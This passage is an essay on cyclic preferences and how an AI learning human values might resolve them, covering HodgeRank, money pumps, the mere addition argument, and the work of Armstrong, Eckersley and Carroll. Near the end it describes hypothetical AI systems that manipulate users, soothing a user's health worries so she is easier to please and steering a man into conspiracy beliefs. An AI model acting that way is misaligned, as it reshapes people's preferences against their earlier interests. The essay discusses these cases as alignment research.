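One reader of niplav's draft replied that resolving human conflicts should draw on people's meta-preferences (their preferences about their own preferences), not just on which repair is simplest. A person's beliefs about which option is really better could also guide the repair. But *Can an irrational agent reason himself to rationality?* (2010) proves that, under two natural conditions on how a repair should respond to such beliefs, an agent with infinitely many options ends up indifferent between all but two of them. The theorem would apply to a dial that turned smoothly, but not to one with 1,001 settings, because that number is finite.

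### Deciding how much each judgment counts

HodgeRank can take account of reliability through its weights. Around a single loop, the comparisons share the conflict in inverse proportion to their weights, so a trusted judgment changes little. If each step on the ten-step dial has weight 1 and the direct comparison has weight w, the score changes at each step by

(0.4 − 3w)/(1 + 10w).

| Weight of the direct comparison | Change in score per step | Score of 10 minus score of 0 |
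|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.293 | −2.93 |
| 1 | −0.236 | −2.36 |
| 0.1 | +0.05 | +0.5 |
| 0 | +0.4 | +4 |

The direction changes at a weight of 0.133. People can use the formula to work out what follows from the judgments they trust, but not to decide which judgments to trust.

Jiang and colleagues also describe a version that minimises the absolute size of the errors instead of their squares, which makes it less sensitive to outliers. On this loop, it assigns the entire conflict of 7 to the comparison with the lowest weight. If each weight is the number of answers collected, that is the comparison people have been asked about least. With equal weights, every way of dividing the 7 among the comparisons is equally good, so the choice is arbitrary again.

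### Pricing each setting against a distant one

Voorhoeve and Binmore think Alice should distrust her preferences between neighbouring notches, which they see as an artefact of how the options were arranged. In their view, she ignored the difference in pain because neighbouring notches feel so similar, and she should replace these preferences by comparing the notches in a way that doesn't invite this shortcut.

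In their method, Alice imagines herself at notch 0 and puts a price on every other notch. The price is the sum she would have to receive at notch 0 to be indifferent between staying there and moving to that one. It is negative if she would pay to stay. She prices the notches in an order that puts each one far from the one before, so that she isn't tempted to judge it by its neighbour.

Voorhoeve and Binmore give two invented prices:

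- At notch 11, Alice has $110,000 and a 19 per cent chance of slight discomfort at any given time. She would need $60,000 to be as well off at notch 0.
- At notch 749, she has $7.49 million and is always in great or very great pain. She would pay up to $50,000 to stay at notch 0.

Notch 11 is therefore better than notch 749, and the best notch is the one with the highest price. This order is transitive because every notch has a single price.

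That transitivity is not evidence that the prices are right. Comparisons with a single baseline form a star, with 0 in the middle and no loops, so HodgeRank would fit them with no remainder even if Alice had named prices at random. The cross-checks therefore matter more than the prices. Voorhoeve and Binmore describe two. Alice can compare notches 11 and 749 directly, and she can price everything again from a different baseline. At notch 1,000, with $10 million, she might consider moving to notch 11 as good as receiving another $2 million, and moving to notch 749 as good as another $500,000, so she would again rank notch 11 higher.

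Both baselines give the same order, but the difference is $110,000 from notch 0 and $1.5 million from notch 1,000. These figures needn't contradict each other, because an extra dollar may matter less to someone who already has $10 million. But a learner that treated the prices as measures of preference strength would get very different numbers depending on which notch Alice imagined herself at.

Alice could ignore the small difference in pain between notch 0, the baseline, and notch 3, just as she does between any two neighbouring notches. So if a notch this close to the baseline might be the best, she should price it and any other candidates from a baseline far from all of them.

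If the checks give conflicting results, Voorhoeve and Binmore want Alice to ask which judgments she trusts more and how she arrived at them. She then revises some, discards others and checks again, a process they call "jockeying". They model this on how the statistician Leonard Savage responded when he found that his choices between some gambles violated his own theory. He still felt drawn to his original choices, but he redescribed the gambles in a way he considered clearer and changed his mind. Voorhoeve and Binmore admit that people who know about their cycle may also still feel drawn to their original judgments when they see the small steps again.

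A defender of the local judgments will object that the procedure decides the matter in advance. The cross-checks exclude any presentation that would lead Alice to judge by similarity, so her judgments about neighbouring notches can never count against the result. Voorhoeve and Binmore reply in part that the remaining checks could still fail. Tversky's evidence suggests that people are transitive about options that are far apart, but it doesn't guarantee that their direct choices will match their prices. The method therefore tests whether Alice's long-range judgments agree with each other, but showing that they are more accurate than her short-range ones requires a separate argument.

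Prices are also too coarse to settle every choice. If Alice's price for a notch varies by $50,000 from day to day, she can't use it to rank notch 300 against 301. She could still find a range of good notches and choose any of them, much as Quinn recommends.

### The case against the ends

People who distrust the end-to-end judgment in the pain spectrum usually do so because it involves numbers nobody can picture. Pummer (2013), in *Intuitions about large number cases*, calls those who argue this way "Large Number Sceptics" and lists McTaggart, Huemer and Broome among them. Broome thinks tens of billions of people are "beyond intuition" even for the best philosophers. Someone who tries to imagine billions of years of hangnail pain may picture only a few hundred years, and so underrate how bad it would be.

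Experimental evidence supports the premise. In *Estimating Large Numbers* (2013), American adults placed numbers on a line. About half spaced the numbers correctly, but nearly all the others put a million roughly halfway between a thousand and a billion, when it belongs about a thousandth of the way along. People who misplace numbers this way are probably also prone to misjudging harms, though the two mistakes aren't the same.

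The sceptics can still accept that seven billion hangnail pains are worse than 100,000, because more pains are worse when nothing else changes. Comparing hangnail pains with torture is different because intensity changes too, so people have to weigh the number itself.

Pummer grants that nobody can imagine such numbers and tries to show what people would think if they could. He asks whether two years of torture is worse than 4 years' worth of one-minute hangnail pains, then 8 years' worth, and so on up to 128. People can imagine these amounts, for example by picturing 128 people who each have a year of hangnail pains. He argues that if some larger amount were worse than the torture, people's confidence that the torture is worse should fall as the amount grows. For many people it doesn't, so they have reason to think that no amount would be worse. Pummer makes no claim about people whose confidence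 does fall.

How much this shows depends on how long the hangnails would have to last to become worse. If badness is intensity times duration, they become worse after about 200 years. Since 128 years is well over half of that, people's steady confidence at 128 years is good evidence against this simple measure.

But Pummer also considers a rate of exchange at which 10,000 one-minute hangnail pains, about a week's worth, are worse than one second of torture. At that rate, it would take about 1.2 million years of hangnails to outweigh two years of torture. The test would then have covered only about a ten-thousandth of the distance, and even an ideal judge might notice no change. (If confidence depends on the number of doublings, Pummer's examples cover 5 of about 18, which is a fairer trial.)

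A sceptic who relies on that rate could run the argument in reverse, with 20,000 hangnails against two seconds of torture, 30,000 against three, and so on, and claim that confidence never falls. Pummer replies that it does fall for many people once the torture lasts for minutes or hours. People can imagine all these quantities, so a failure to grasp large numbers can't explain the fall. I think this is the better of his two arguments because it doesn't depend on extrapolating far beyond what people can picture.

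At that rate, an hour of torture would correspond to about 68 years of hangnails, which is well within the range he tested.

Doubts about large numbers also apply to many of the steps. In the spectrum that starts with two years of torture and doubles the duration at each step, from the twentieth step on the pains last more than two million years. More than half of the 44 steps therefore compare durations that nobody can imagine. People accept those steps by applying a general rule about trade-offs that they learned from durations they understand. A sceptic who distrusts the comparison between the two ends because the numbers are so large has little reason to trust the rule at such durations.

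The sceptics' argument is very weak in the self-torturer's case, because the sums of money are large but familiar, the pain lasts one lifetime, and the man can try setting 1,000 before he decides. Similarly, the commuter may already know what a year of eating doughnuts is like.

### The case against the steps

The opposite worry is that people neglect small differences. In *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example*, Voorhoeve (2008) applies this worry to Rachels and Temkin's pain spectrum. He argues that similarity-based choice, together with research on how people evaluate episodes of pain, can explain why preferences in that example form a cycle. He concludes that these preferences may result from bias and don't justify giving up the ban on cycles.

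Neglect, the tendency to underrate slight increases in pain, builds up over a long chain because it pushes every step in the same direction. If people's mistakes at different steps were independent, many would cancel out, and the total for the chain would be fairly accurate. The error of 0.7 per step that would explain the ten-step dial adds up to 7 over the whole series. A learner that collected a million more answers about neighbouring settings would measure these judgments more precisely, but it would not remove the bias.

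However, choices alone can't show that the bias lies in the steps. Tversky's additive difference model produces a cycle when a difference of two points counts for more than twice as much as a difference of one. The same choices would result whether people underrate the small difference or overrate the large one. Ranyard and colleagues found that most people with cycles seemed to weigh small differences instead of ignoring them, which makes it harder to dismiss the judgments about the steps as oversights.

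Other evidence can help decide which judgment to give up. If a man tries setting 1,000, hates it, and would return all the money to escape, his experience supports the end-to-end judgment. If he says he accepted each advance without considering the pain, that counts against the step-by-step judgments. But if he considered the pain carefully each time and still wanted the money, a learner has less reason to overrule those judgments.

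For pain, a learner could also avoid both problems by asking about differences in intensity too large to ignore and durations short enough to imagine. For example, five steps along the spectrum, two years of torture have become 64 years of pain at 59 per cent of the intensity. Many people might consider the 64 years worse, which would support trading intensity for duration at least that far along the spectrum. The learner could then ask them to compare the two years of torture with 64 years of pain at half the intensity, a quarter, and so on down to a hangnail. Their answers would show how far they accept the trade within a human lifetime, but not how they would judge a trillion years of pain.

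## Whether a derived conclusion counts as a preference

Asking a person about manageable amounts can show how far they accept a trade. Beyond that point, a designer has to decide how an AI should treat conclusions the person never endorsed. The mere addition argument is a good test case. Suppose Ana, who has never studied population ethics, asks an AI to plan the settlement of other planets. The AI starts from A, a population of ten billion people at a welfare level of 100. Ana accepts both steps of the argument, adding people with good lives and then sharing welfare more equally. As in the earlier example, repeating these steps 44 times leads to Z, a vast population at a welfare level just under 1. Ana thinks Z is far worse than A.

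The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a stronger version than Parfit's, in which the addition also benefits everyone who already exists. If the first ten billion people rise from 100 to 101 when the others join them, Ana will probably call the larger population better, so she can't avoid the conclusion by calling the two populations incomparable.

In *Integral versus differential ethics*, Stuart Armstrong distinguishes differential reasoners, who trust every step and accept Z, from integral reasoners, who trust their judgment about Z and reject a step. One reader replied that people who give up exactly one intuition, with no particular reason to choose one over another, will usually end up as integral thinkers because there are more steps than conclusions. Armstrong leans towards integral reasoning about populations, but concedes in *Integral vs differential ethics, continued* that the choice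 of which step to reject is fairly arbitrary, like the choice of where a heap of sand stops being a heap.

Several readers of the first post accepted Z on its own merits, and one opposed contraception partly for that reason. These readers have no conflict to resolve, so an AI serving them could record their end-to-end judgment instead of deriving one. Ana's case is harder because she has given the opposite judgment.

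### If people want to be consistent

Ana presumably wants her values to be consistent, but that isn't enough reason to count "Z is better than A" among her preferences. She can't consistently keep all her judgments, but she could resolve the conflict equally well by giving up her verdict on Z or by rejecting one of the steps and still preferring A.

Carlsmith asks why an anti-realist, someone who thinks there are no objective ethical truths to discover, should try to make their intuitions fit together. A realist has a reason to, because they can treat intuitions as evidence about a truth that doesn't contradict itself. Carlsmith's realist friends tend to be total utilitarians, who think the best population is the one with the most total welfare. They accept conclusions like Z despite finding them horrible, and say they would drop these conclusions if they became anti-realists. An AI that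 recorded only "prefers Z" for one of these friends would miss that the preference depends on a belief in objective ethical truths.

An anti-realist might answer that consistency is just one more thing Ana cares about. Carlsmith thinks plain consistency is more than that, since nobody can both buy a suit and not buy it, however little they care about logic. A cycle is different, because Ana can choose the larger population at every step and still choose A over Z. She needs a further rule only when she has to choose from all the populations at once. If transitivity is just one of her values, the AI has to work out how much she cares about it, and Carlsmith doubts that a taste for orderly values would outweigh something like the loss of a utopia.

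Carlsmith is also not convinced by the argument that Ana could end up paying to trade in a circle. She could notice the circle, choose one option and stick to it. Becoming consistent could also leave her worse off. If she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, she frustrates one of those preferences wherever she stops trading, and she may care about it more than the dollar she saves. Carlsmith thinks there are better arguments for transitivity, including one that pairs up lotteries much as Huemer paired up pains, but Ana can't work out from any of them which judgment to abandon.

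The best argument for taking derived conclusions seriously comes from moral progress. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview, Armstrong points out that a fairly straight line leads from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, although the people who wrote those words didn't intend it. An AI that ignored every conclusion its users hadn't already endorsed would have missed this one. Carlsmith raises a similar worry about people who follow their gut, since slaveholders could have defended themselves that way. Ana's case differs because she has considered Z directly and rejects it, whereas later generations came to endorse votes for women when they considered the idea directly.

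### What people would want on reflection

Ana might change her mind if she thought about it for longer. In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. On this view, a conclusion Ana never endorsed would count if she would reach it on reflection. The AI wouldn't simply chain her answers, because reflection might lead her to reject a step, or transitivity itself.

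This is appealing because Ana may be wrong about what a life in Z is like, or may have missed a flaw in one of the steps. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts, as a partial solution, a modest version in which an AI serves the preferences a person would have if better informed. Wei Dai, who has long written about the philosophy of AI safety, goes further. Dai thinks people work out what they value partly by doing philosophy, and would like humanity to keep its options open while it learns to do philosophy well.

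But the people who have thought longest about population ethics still disagree. Huemer has defended the Repugnant Conclusion, most of his colleagues reject it, and Temkin can't decide which principle to drop. So Ana's conclusion might depend on which arguments she met first. Carlsmith suspects that appeals to what a person would value on reflection assume she already has a utility function, hidden inside her "like the tree inside a seed". He sees ethics as an especially general form of deciding what to do. If he is right, an AI that worked out what Ana would conclude on reflection might be making a decision for her that she has not yet made.

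In practice, the AI would predict the verdict of a much wiser Ana and plan the settlements accordingly. If the prediction was wrong, the real Ana might have no way to tell, because she would expect her wiser self to disagree with her on some things.

### Stopping after one question

Armstrong proposes to extrapolate much less. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, he starts from the mental model a person is using at a given moment. For Ana, its variables might be how many people exist and how well they live. If she thinks one set of values for these variables is better than another, she has a preference, with a direction and a strength. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes such partial preferences as simple comparisons tied to the model the person was using at the time.

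People hold few such comparisons in mind at once, so Armstrong also counts those that a short prompt would bring up, such as a friend's question or something on television. The person has to think about the prompt but doesn't have to answer it. The prompt must be the first of its kind within some period, perhaps a week, so that the AI reflects the person's values and has little chance to change them. Nobody could try every prompt on a real person, so the AI would have to estimate the reactions.

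A *one-step hypothetical* is a prompt of this kind about something the person hasn't considered before. Armstrong gives the repugnant conclusion as an example, so Ana's rejection of Z counts. Her approval of each step also counts when the AI imagines asking her about that step alone. The claim that Z is better *because* she approved the steps doesn't count unless a short prompt would make her believe it. In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, Armstrong (2019) discusses a person's attitude to a violin and thinks an AI could ask one or two questions before the attitude changed and made any further answers unreliable.

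A reader of that post asked whether the first answers might be the unreliable ones. The worry is reasonable because a first reaction to an unfamiliar idea can be a poor guide to what someone cares about. Armstrong expects answers to one-step hypotheticals to vary with wording and timing, and to contradict each other more often than answers to familiar questions do. He thinks the pattern of contradictions is informative.

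Under this rule, the AI would record Ana's approval of all 88 steps and her rejection of Z, but would not add a preference for Z, so it would not treat its own conclusion as hers. The recorded preferences would still form a cycle, and Armstrong wants the AI to end up with a utility function because he thinks agents without one tend to move towards having one anyway.

### Giving an argument a weight

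Armstrong describes a case much like Ana's. A person has a vague preference for total utilitarianism, some egalitarian preferences, a stock of examples of good and bad societies from history and fiction, and a general liking for simple theories. The AI estimates that this person would accept the logic of the mere addition argument but recoil from its conclusion.

Armstrong gives each preference a weight and adds them up. The argument appeals to the person's liking for simplicity, so it adds some of that weight to total utilitarianism. But it works only for someone who thinks in terms of totals, so Armstrong scales the extra weight by how strongly the person favours total utilitarianism over equality. With illustrative weights of 4 for total welfare, 2 for equality, 5 for the examples and 3 for simplicity, the argument adds 3 × 4/(4 + 2) = 2, and the result is

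U = (4 + 2)U_total + 2U_equality + 5U_examples.

Each utility is min-max normalised, running from 0 for the worst available outcome to 1 for the best. The argument therefore doesn't prove anything about what the person wants. It counts as one influence among several, including their dislike of Z.

Armstrong admits that the AI could instead judge the argument by all of the person's preferences at once, in which case the argument would fail and add nothing. He gives it weight anyway because it sounds persuasive even to people who should reject it. This reason is questionable because it rewards an argument for sounding good.

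The choice can decide the outcome. Suppose Ana has the weights above and her examples amount to caring about average welfare. A and Z are both perfectly equal, so they tie on equality. A scores 5 for its average and Z scores 6 for its total, so Z wins. Without the argument's extra 2 points, Z would score 4 and A would win.

Here the sum favours worlds that sacrifice one value entirely to the other, whereas Armstrong expects a sum of this kind to rule them out and favour compromises. After 22 rounds, halfway along, the total is still a tiny fraction of Z's and the average has already fallen below 10, so that population scores less than half a point on the two together. *Relative exchange rate between preferences* mentions a later alternative, a "smoothmin", which gives extra weight to whichever value is doing worst. A simple version would choose the population whose lower score is highest.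 If total welfare is scored in proportion to its size, this rule picks the population after 37 rounds, where people live at a level of about 2. If every round's growth in the total counts equally instead, it picks the one after 12 rounds, at a level of about 28, so the scale matters at least as much as the rule for combining the scores.

*Toy model piece 2* contains a case in which the sum does find a compromise. Armstrong imagines a hundred people and two preferences. One is that every additional smile makes the world better, and the other is that it gets creepy once 95 or more people are smiling. He scores a world with n people smiling as

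- U₁ = 2n − 100 for more smiles, and
- U₂ = 2 × min(94 − n, 0) for avoiding creepiness.

This time he divides each score by the gap between its best and its average value, which is 100 for U₁ and 42/101 for U₂. Beyond 94 smiles, each additional smile adds 0.02 on the first scale and subtracts about 4.8 on the second, so with equal weights the best number of smiles is 94. The dislike of universal smiling is outweighed only if its weight is less than 21/5050 (about 1/240) of the weight on smiles.

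The calculation extends to other chains. If a series has N equal steps and the person's dislike grows evenly over the last m of them, the dislike prevails when its relative weight exceeds

m(m + 1)/(N(N + 1)).

If Ana considered each of the 44 rounds an equal improvement but increasingly disliked the last 20, her dislike would need about 21 per cent as much weight as her approval to offset it. Dividing every round into ten smaller ones would barely change that figure. This is an advantage over the method of making the fewest changes, where dividing a dial into finer steps added votes against the chain.

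However, the advantage depends on the normalisation. With the min-max scaling of the population example, the dislike of universal smiling would need a relative weight of 0.06, more than ten times as much. The method also favours people who object to a few outcomes over people who insist on a few. If someone disliked smiles but liked a world of nearly universal smiling, the second preference would need almost twice the weight of the first to prevail.

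People also have preferences about their own preferences, such as Ana's liking for simple theories. Armstrong lets these change the weights given to preferences, and strong ones can change how preferences are combined. He tries to stop them from repeatedly increasing their own weight, as "I want a simple moral system" could do because it is itself a simple principle. A wish to believe any long theory that sounds convincing would be more dangerous. If the AI gave that wish enough weight, whoever wrote the most persuasive theory could replace the rest of Ana's values, and that writer might be the AI itself. Giving less weight to extreme cases would offer some protection, but it would weaken her rejection of Z as well as the argument for it.

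### Wei Dai's objections

Dai first asks what "best" and "worst" mean in the normalisation used in the population example. Suppose a person wants as much happiness in the universe as possible. If the AI imagines what the person could do with unlimited ability, the best outcome is a universe full of happiness. If it imagines what they could realistically do, the best might be their eight-billionth share of the universe. The two ranges differ by a factor of eight billion. For a value with steeply diminishing returns, they might differ only by a factor of 2 or 100, so the choice of range greatly changes the balance between the two values.

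Armstrong answered that he meant the best and worst that the person could realistically do. Dai found it strange that an AI would then attribute different values to two people who differed only in how capable they were. Armstrong replied that the range measures how much is at stake for a value in the person's choices. If someone is about to program a powerful AI, the stakes include everything that AI might do.

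The stakes change over time, so Armstrong would normalise once and keep the result. Dai thought people would almost certainly regret this, and took that as a sign that something was wrong with the idea. Armstrong thinks any normalisation based on expected outcomes has this feature. He considered measuring how strongly people approve of particular examples instead, but that would copy their insensitivity to large numbers. The worry is serious in Ana's case, because the weight given to her concern for total welfare depends on how many people the AI thinks she could create on the day it does the calculation.

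Dai's other objection is a philosophical one to Armstrong's suggestion that standard machine learning could extend partial preferences into complete ones. Dai values positive conscious experiences but has no way to tell whether an arbitrary physical system has any, and doesn't see how machine learning could settle that. Armstrong agreed that current methods couldn't, but thought the problem belonged to an earlier stage, in which the AI works out what people's concepts refer to.

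Dai also asked about people who want to discover their values by doing philosophy, such as the philosopher William MacAskill. To respect that wish, the AI would seemingly have to learn to do philosophy itself. Armstrong expected his method to produce a result that MacAskill would find understandable but rather ad hoc. Armstrong is aiming for an adequate result because he doesn't believe people have true values to discover.

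Dai is less sure of that, because if total utilitarianism turned out to be true, a compromise that gave it only a small share of the universe would be a terrible outcome. Armstrong said he would defer to anyone with compelling reasons for such a theory, but considered this very unlikely. Fixing the weights in advance is risky if Armstrong is wrong, and Dai suggested presenting the method as a second-best option for when competition forces someone to choose.

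### Leaving the conflict in place

A designer could also decline to resolve the cycle. Eckersley argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have objective functions in the strict sense. He starts from theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, each showing that no complete ranking of populations can satisfy a short list of plausible principles. One of the theorems is a tightened version of mere addition. Learning from human feedback doesn't avoid the problem, because people's answers to a series of paired choices reflect the same conflicting principles.

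Eckersley would let the AI be uncertain. It could leave some pairs of populations unranked, but then it must leave at least two comparisons in the cycle open, for the same reason that Handfield's man needed two gaps among his ordeals. Or it could spread its probability over many complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one judgment in the cycle, so the judgments' probabilities of being violated add up to at least 1. In a cycle of k judgments, at least one therefore has a probability of 1/k or more of being violated.

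That is 25 per cent for a cycle of four judgments. Ana's cycle has 89, including her rejection of Z, so the AI could be almost 99 per cent confident in every one of them and still have to choose a population. If exactly one judgment is wrong, and each is equally likely to be wrong, all 89 populations have the same chance of being the best. One of Eckersley's suggested rules is to take the option most likely to be best if it leads by some margin, and otherwise to ask a human. The AI would always ask in this case. Another rule is to choose at random among options with a good enough chance of being best. If all 89 qualified, the AI would choose a population living at a level below 10 for Ana nearly half the time.

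Eckersley admits that no way of acting under such uncertainty is ideal. Doing nothing is a choice too, and it might leave Ana with no settlements at all. He still thinks it would be irresponsible to build in one side of an unresolved dispute. He also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents certain of an open-ended goal will nearly always try to disempower others, while uncertain agents won't unless the others threaten a wide range of goals.

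An AI has to recognise hard choices before it can leave them open. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* argues that current agents can't recognise them, because their designers build them to optimise. A weighted sum always ranks one of A and Z above the other or scores them equally. The usual alternative is to list every option that no other option beats on all objectives. That list would include both A, which has the higher average, and Z, which has the higher total. But the same method would also list both preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, even though nobody finds that choice hard.

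The paper suggests giving the agent several reward models with slightly different weights. If they all score the same option highest, the agent has a preference, and if they disagree, the agent reports a hard choice. With the weights used for Ana above, Z scores highest in a model that gives the mere addition argument its extra 2 points, and A scores highest in a model that leaves them out, so the agent would report that it can't rank them. The proposal is untested and would probably make agents slower and more expensive. Someone would also have to decide which weights are permissible.

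Leaving a conflict unresolved can work well when people have time to decide. The paper describes a study in which researchers simulated hundreds of ways to allocate livers for transplant, showed which did worse on every count, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. An AI could do the same for Ana by discarding plans that are bad by all her standards and showing her what she would give up with each of the others. She might then deliberate and form a preference she didn't have before. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* doubts that AI agents can form new preferences themselves, since they would have to change their own objectives, and letting them do so carries risks.

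### Looking behind the preferences

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong target for AI alignment. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, they say people construct preferences from their reasons and values. A person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs those standards against each other where possible, and decides. The weighing can differ between contexts, and sometimes it gives no answer. For example, someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and security in a country without political freedom may have no preference.

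An AI that took this view would ask Ana why she rejects Z. She might be imagining people in misery, which would be a misunderstanding, because lives in Z are still worth living. Or she might think that such lives have no room for friendship or art. The AI could then ask at which point in the series those disappear, and her answer would give her a reason to reject a particular step. Armstrong similarly says in *Toy model piece 2* that the proper way to resolve the conflict over smiles is to ask why people value smiling and why they find it creepy when everyone does it. This seems the most promising way to handle a derived conclusion, because it can show Ana where her own reasons stop supporting the series. If she has no further reason for rejecting Z, though, the conflict between her judgments remains.

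Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learning a reward function for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade cost against quality. They want broader AI systems to follow norms that suit their role and that stakeholders negotiate and agree on. A settlement planner might have a duty to explain its options but no authority to choose between A and Z, so it would never need to decide whether Ana "really" prefers Z.

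However, the norms can also conflict. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* points out that a planner's duties to promote welfare and to protect existing communities could lead to the same hard choice. It also raises the concern that writing such norms relies more on experts, and is therefore less democratic, than learning from the preferences of many people. Eckersley notes that methods that pool the preferences of existing people may favour them over future people. Negotiated norms face the same problem in population ethics, because nearly everyone who would live in Z has yet to be born and cannot take part in the negotiation.

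## Acting on the steps one at a time

An AI that never counts Z among Ana's preferences could still bring about Z by asking her about one step at a time and carrying out each step she approves. She would sincerely say yes 88 times and still end up with a world she thinks is far worse than the one she started with.

Ana's consent to one step covers only that step, and carrying out a chain is harder to undo than inferring its conclusion. She can correct a wrong entry in a list of her preferences, but she can't undo the creation of 10²³ people.

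### Paying to keep what you already have

The best-known danger of accepting every attractive offer is the money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes a professor in 1955 who holds contract A while his dean holds B and C.

| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

The professor prefers contract A to B and B to C, because in each case the first offers more prestige for slightly less pay. But he prefers C to A because C pays a lot more. Starting with A, he pays the dean $20 to exchange it for C, another $20 to exchange C for B, and another $20 to exchange B for A. He now has his original contract but is $60 poorer, and the dean can offer him the same trades again.

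The person making the offers need not mean any harm. In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty (2014) imagines a kindly ice-cream seller who wants customers to get the ice cream they prefer and lets them decide how small a fee to pay. A customer with cyclic preferences still ends up poorer and no better off in any way. A helpful assistant that charged a little for each change could have the same effect.

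A professor who knows all three offers in advance can do better. He sees that if he accepted the second offer, he would also accept the third and end up with A and $60 poorer. He would rather have C and be $20 poorer, so he will refuse the second offer. The first offer therefore amounts to C for $20. He accepts it and keeps C, so the pump fails because he has paid only for something he wanted.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, rearrange the offers so that foresight works against him. In the dean's office, their version would go like this. The dean first asks for $20 to let the professor keep A and end the meeting. If he refuses, the dean offers him B for A at no charge, and if he refuses that too, C for A. The professor reasons backwards:

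1. He would accept the last offer, because he prefers C to A.
2. Refusing B therefore means getting C. He prefers B to C, so he would accept B.
3. Refusing to pay therefore means getting B. He prefers A to B, even at a cost of $20, so he pays.

The professor could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson describes a longer version with 50,001 offers. If the professor would always pay another $20 for a contract he prefers, however much he had already agreed to pay, he would end up paying $1,000,020 at the outset to keep A.

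An earlier pump, in Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), relied on a persistent exploiter who repeats offers after a refusal. Rabinowicz also assumed that the victim would keep trusting his own rationality after choosing irrationally. The simpler pump doesn't need this assumption because the predicted choice ends the series immediately.

The same construction works on cycles of any length, including the self-torturer's. Someone offers to leave him at 0 for good in return for a small fee. If he refuses, they offer him setting 1,000 with its $10 million, then 999 if he refuses that, and so on down to 1. He prefers 1 to 0, so he would accept the last offer. Refusing 2 would therefore leave him at 1, and he prefers 2 to 1, so he would accept 2. The same reasoning applies to each earlier offer, so he would accept 1,000. He thinks 1,000 is worse than 0, so he pays the fee. He could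 stay at 0 for free by resolving to refuse every offer, as Quinn would advise, though Gustafsson finds fault with all six accounts of such resolve in the literature.

Ahmed (2016), in *Exploiting Cyclic Preference*, defends people with cyclic preferences by proposing a rule called self-regulation. Where possible, they should avoid any option that could lead to a result they wouldn't pick if they could choose directly among all the results. The professor wouldn't pick A at a cost of $20 when he could pick A for free, so he refuses to pay. Gustafsson replies that the professor still prefers A at a cost of $20 to B, which he will get if he refuses.

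Gustafsson also designs a money pump for people who follow the rule. Suppose the professor would pay $40 to exchange a contract for one he prefers. The dean will give him A, B or C at random, then offer to exchange it for the contract he prefers to it, for $40. The professor knows he will accept. He would then have the same equal chances of each contract and $40 less, so he pays $20 beforehand to cancel the later offer. He could have had the draw for free by refusing both the cancellation and the exchange, but he can't count on himself to refuse the exchange. Self-regulation doesn't help, because he wouldn't have picked either of the results he can expect.

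Ahmed also answers that in the simpler pump a self-regulating person does avoid exploitation, even if the choice is irrational. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant to whether cyclic preferences are rational. But it matters a good deal to someone designing an assistant, who mainly wants users not to lose their money. Cubitt and Sugden's *On money pumps* (2001) shows that behaviour can violate all the standard consistency assumptions and still be invulnerable to money pumps. A designer may therefore be able to protect users without first making their preferences consistent.

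### Trades that lead anywhere

A money pump returns an agent to where it started, with less money. The AI researcher Katja Grace describes a more general problem, in which acceptable trades can leave an incoherent agent with almost any combination of goods. She draws a graph of apples against dollars, where an indifference curve joins all the combinations that the agent likes equally. An agent that is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2, has two sets of curves that cross.

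Suppose this agent has four apples and no money. It sells two apples for $1 each and buys one back for $2, then does the same again. It now has two apples and no money, and it was indifferent to every trade. Other sequences would leave it with more than it started with. Someone who chose which trades to offer could move it to any point on the graph by combining the two rates.

Grace isn't sure that every incoherence spreads this far. Jay's cycle involves only three jobs, so free swaps would just move him among them. But if a person's cycle involves something they trade for many other things, such as money, inconsistent prices for one item can affect the rest.

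Grace then asks whether the agent has any reason to become coherent. An observer will say that it lost two apples for nothing. But from the agent's point of view, the loss is equivalent to four trades it didn't mind, and it's unclear why it should reform because of the loss and ignore the trades. By the same reasoning, it could decide to become less coherent. She adds that slightly incoherent people don't seem to be indifferent between everything and that people seem to become more coherent over time, and she would like to know why.

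Her puzzle resembles the conflict between the steps and the ends of a chain. The professor's three swaps suggest that he is better off at the end, while a direct comparison suggests that he is worse off. The direct comparison is much easier to trust because he has the same job and $60 less, with no trade-off. That loss gives him a good reason to change something. He could instead keep his cyclic preferences and stop minding that he pays for nothing, but few people would want to. His case gives less guidance about the dial, where comparing the two ends does involve a trade-off.

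### When the steps change the person

Money-pump arguments assume that preferences stay the same throughout, but an assistant that talks to someone every day may change what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) begins with a woman who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Some time afterwards she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If developers had trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it might have learned to soothe her worries about her health, because that would make her easier to please. She really would end up satisfied, though her earlier self might have been horrified.

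Carroll and colleagues describe such cases with a dynamic reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is a model in which an AI repeatedly takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The dynamic version adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same action can score high under one θ and low under another. The AI's actions can also change θ.

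In one example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. The original Bob scores this at −100 and the converted Bob at +100. If the AI does it ten times, the total depends on which Bob's scores it adds up.

| Whose preferences count | Total over ten steps |
|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −1,000 |
| Bob's at each moment | +800 |
| Bob's at the end | +1,000 |

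Carroll and colleagues argue that existing methods make this choice implicitly. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come closest to using people's preferences at each moment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback comes closest to using the preferences people have at the end, because they judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

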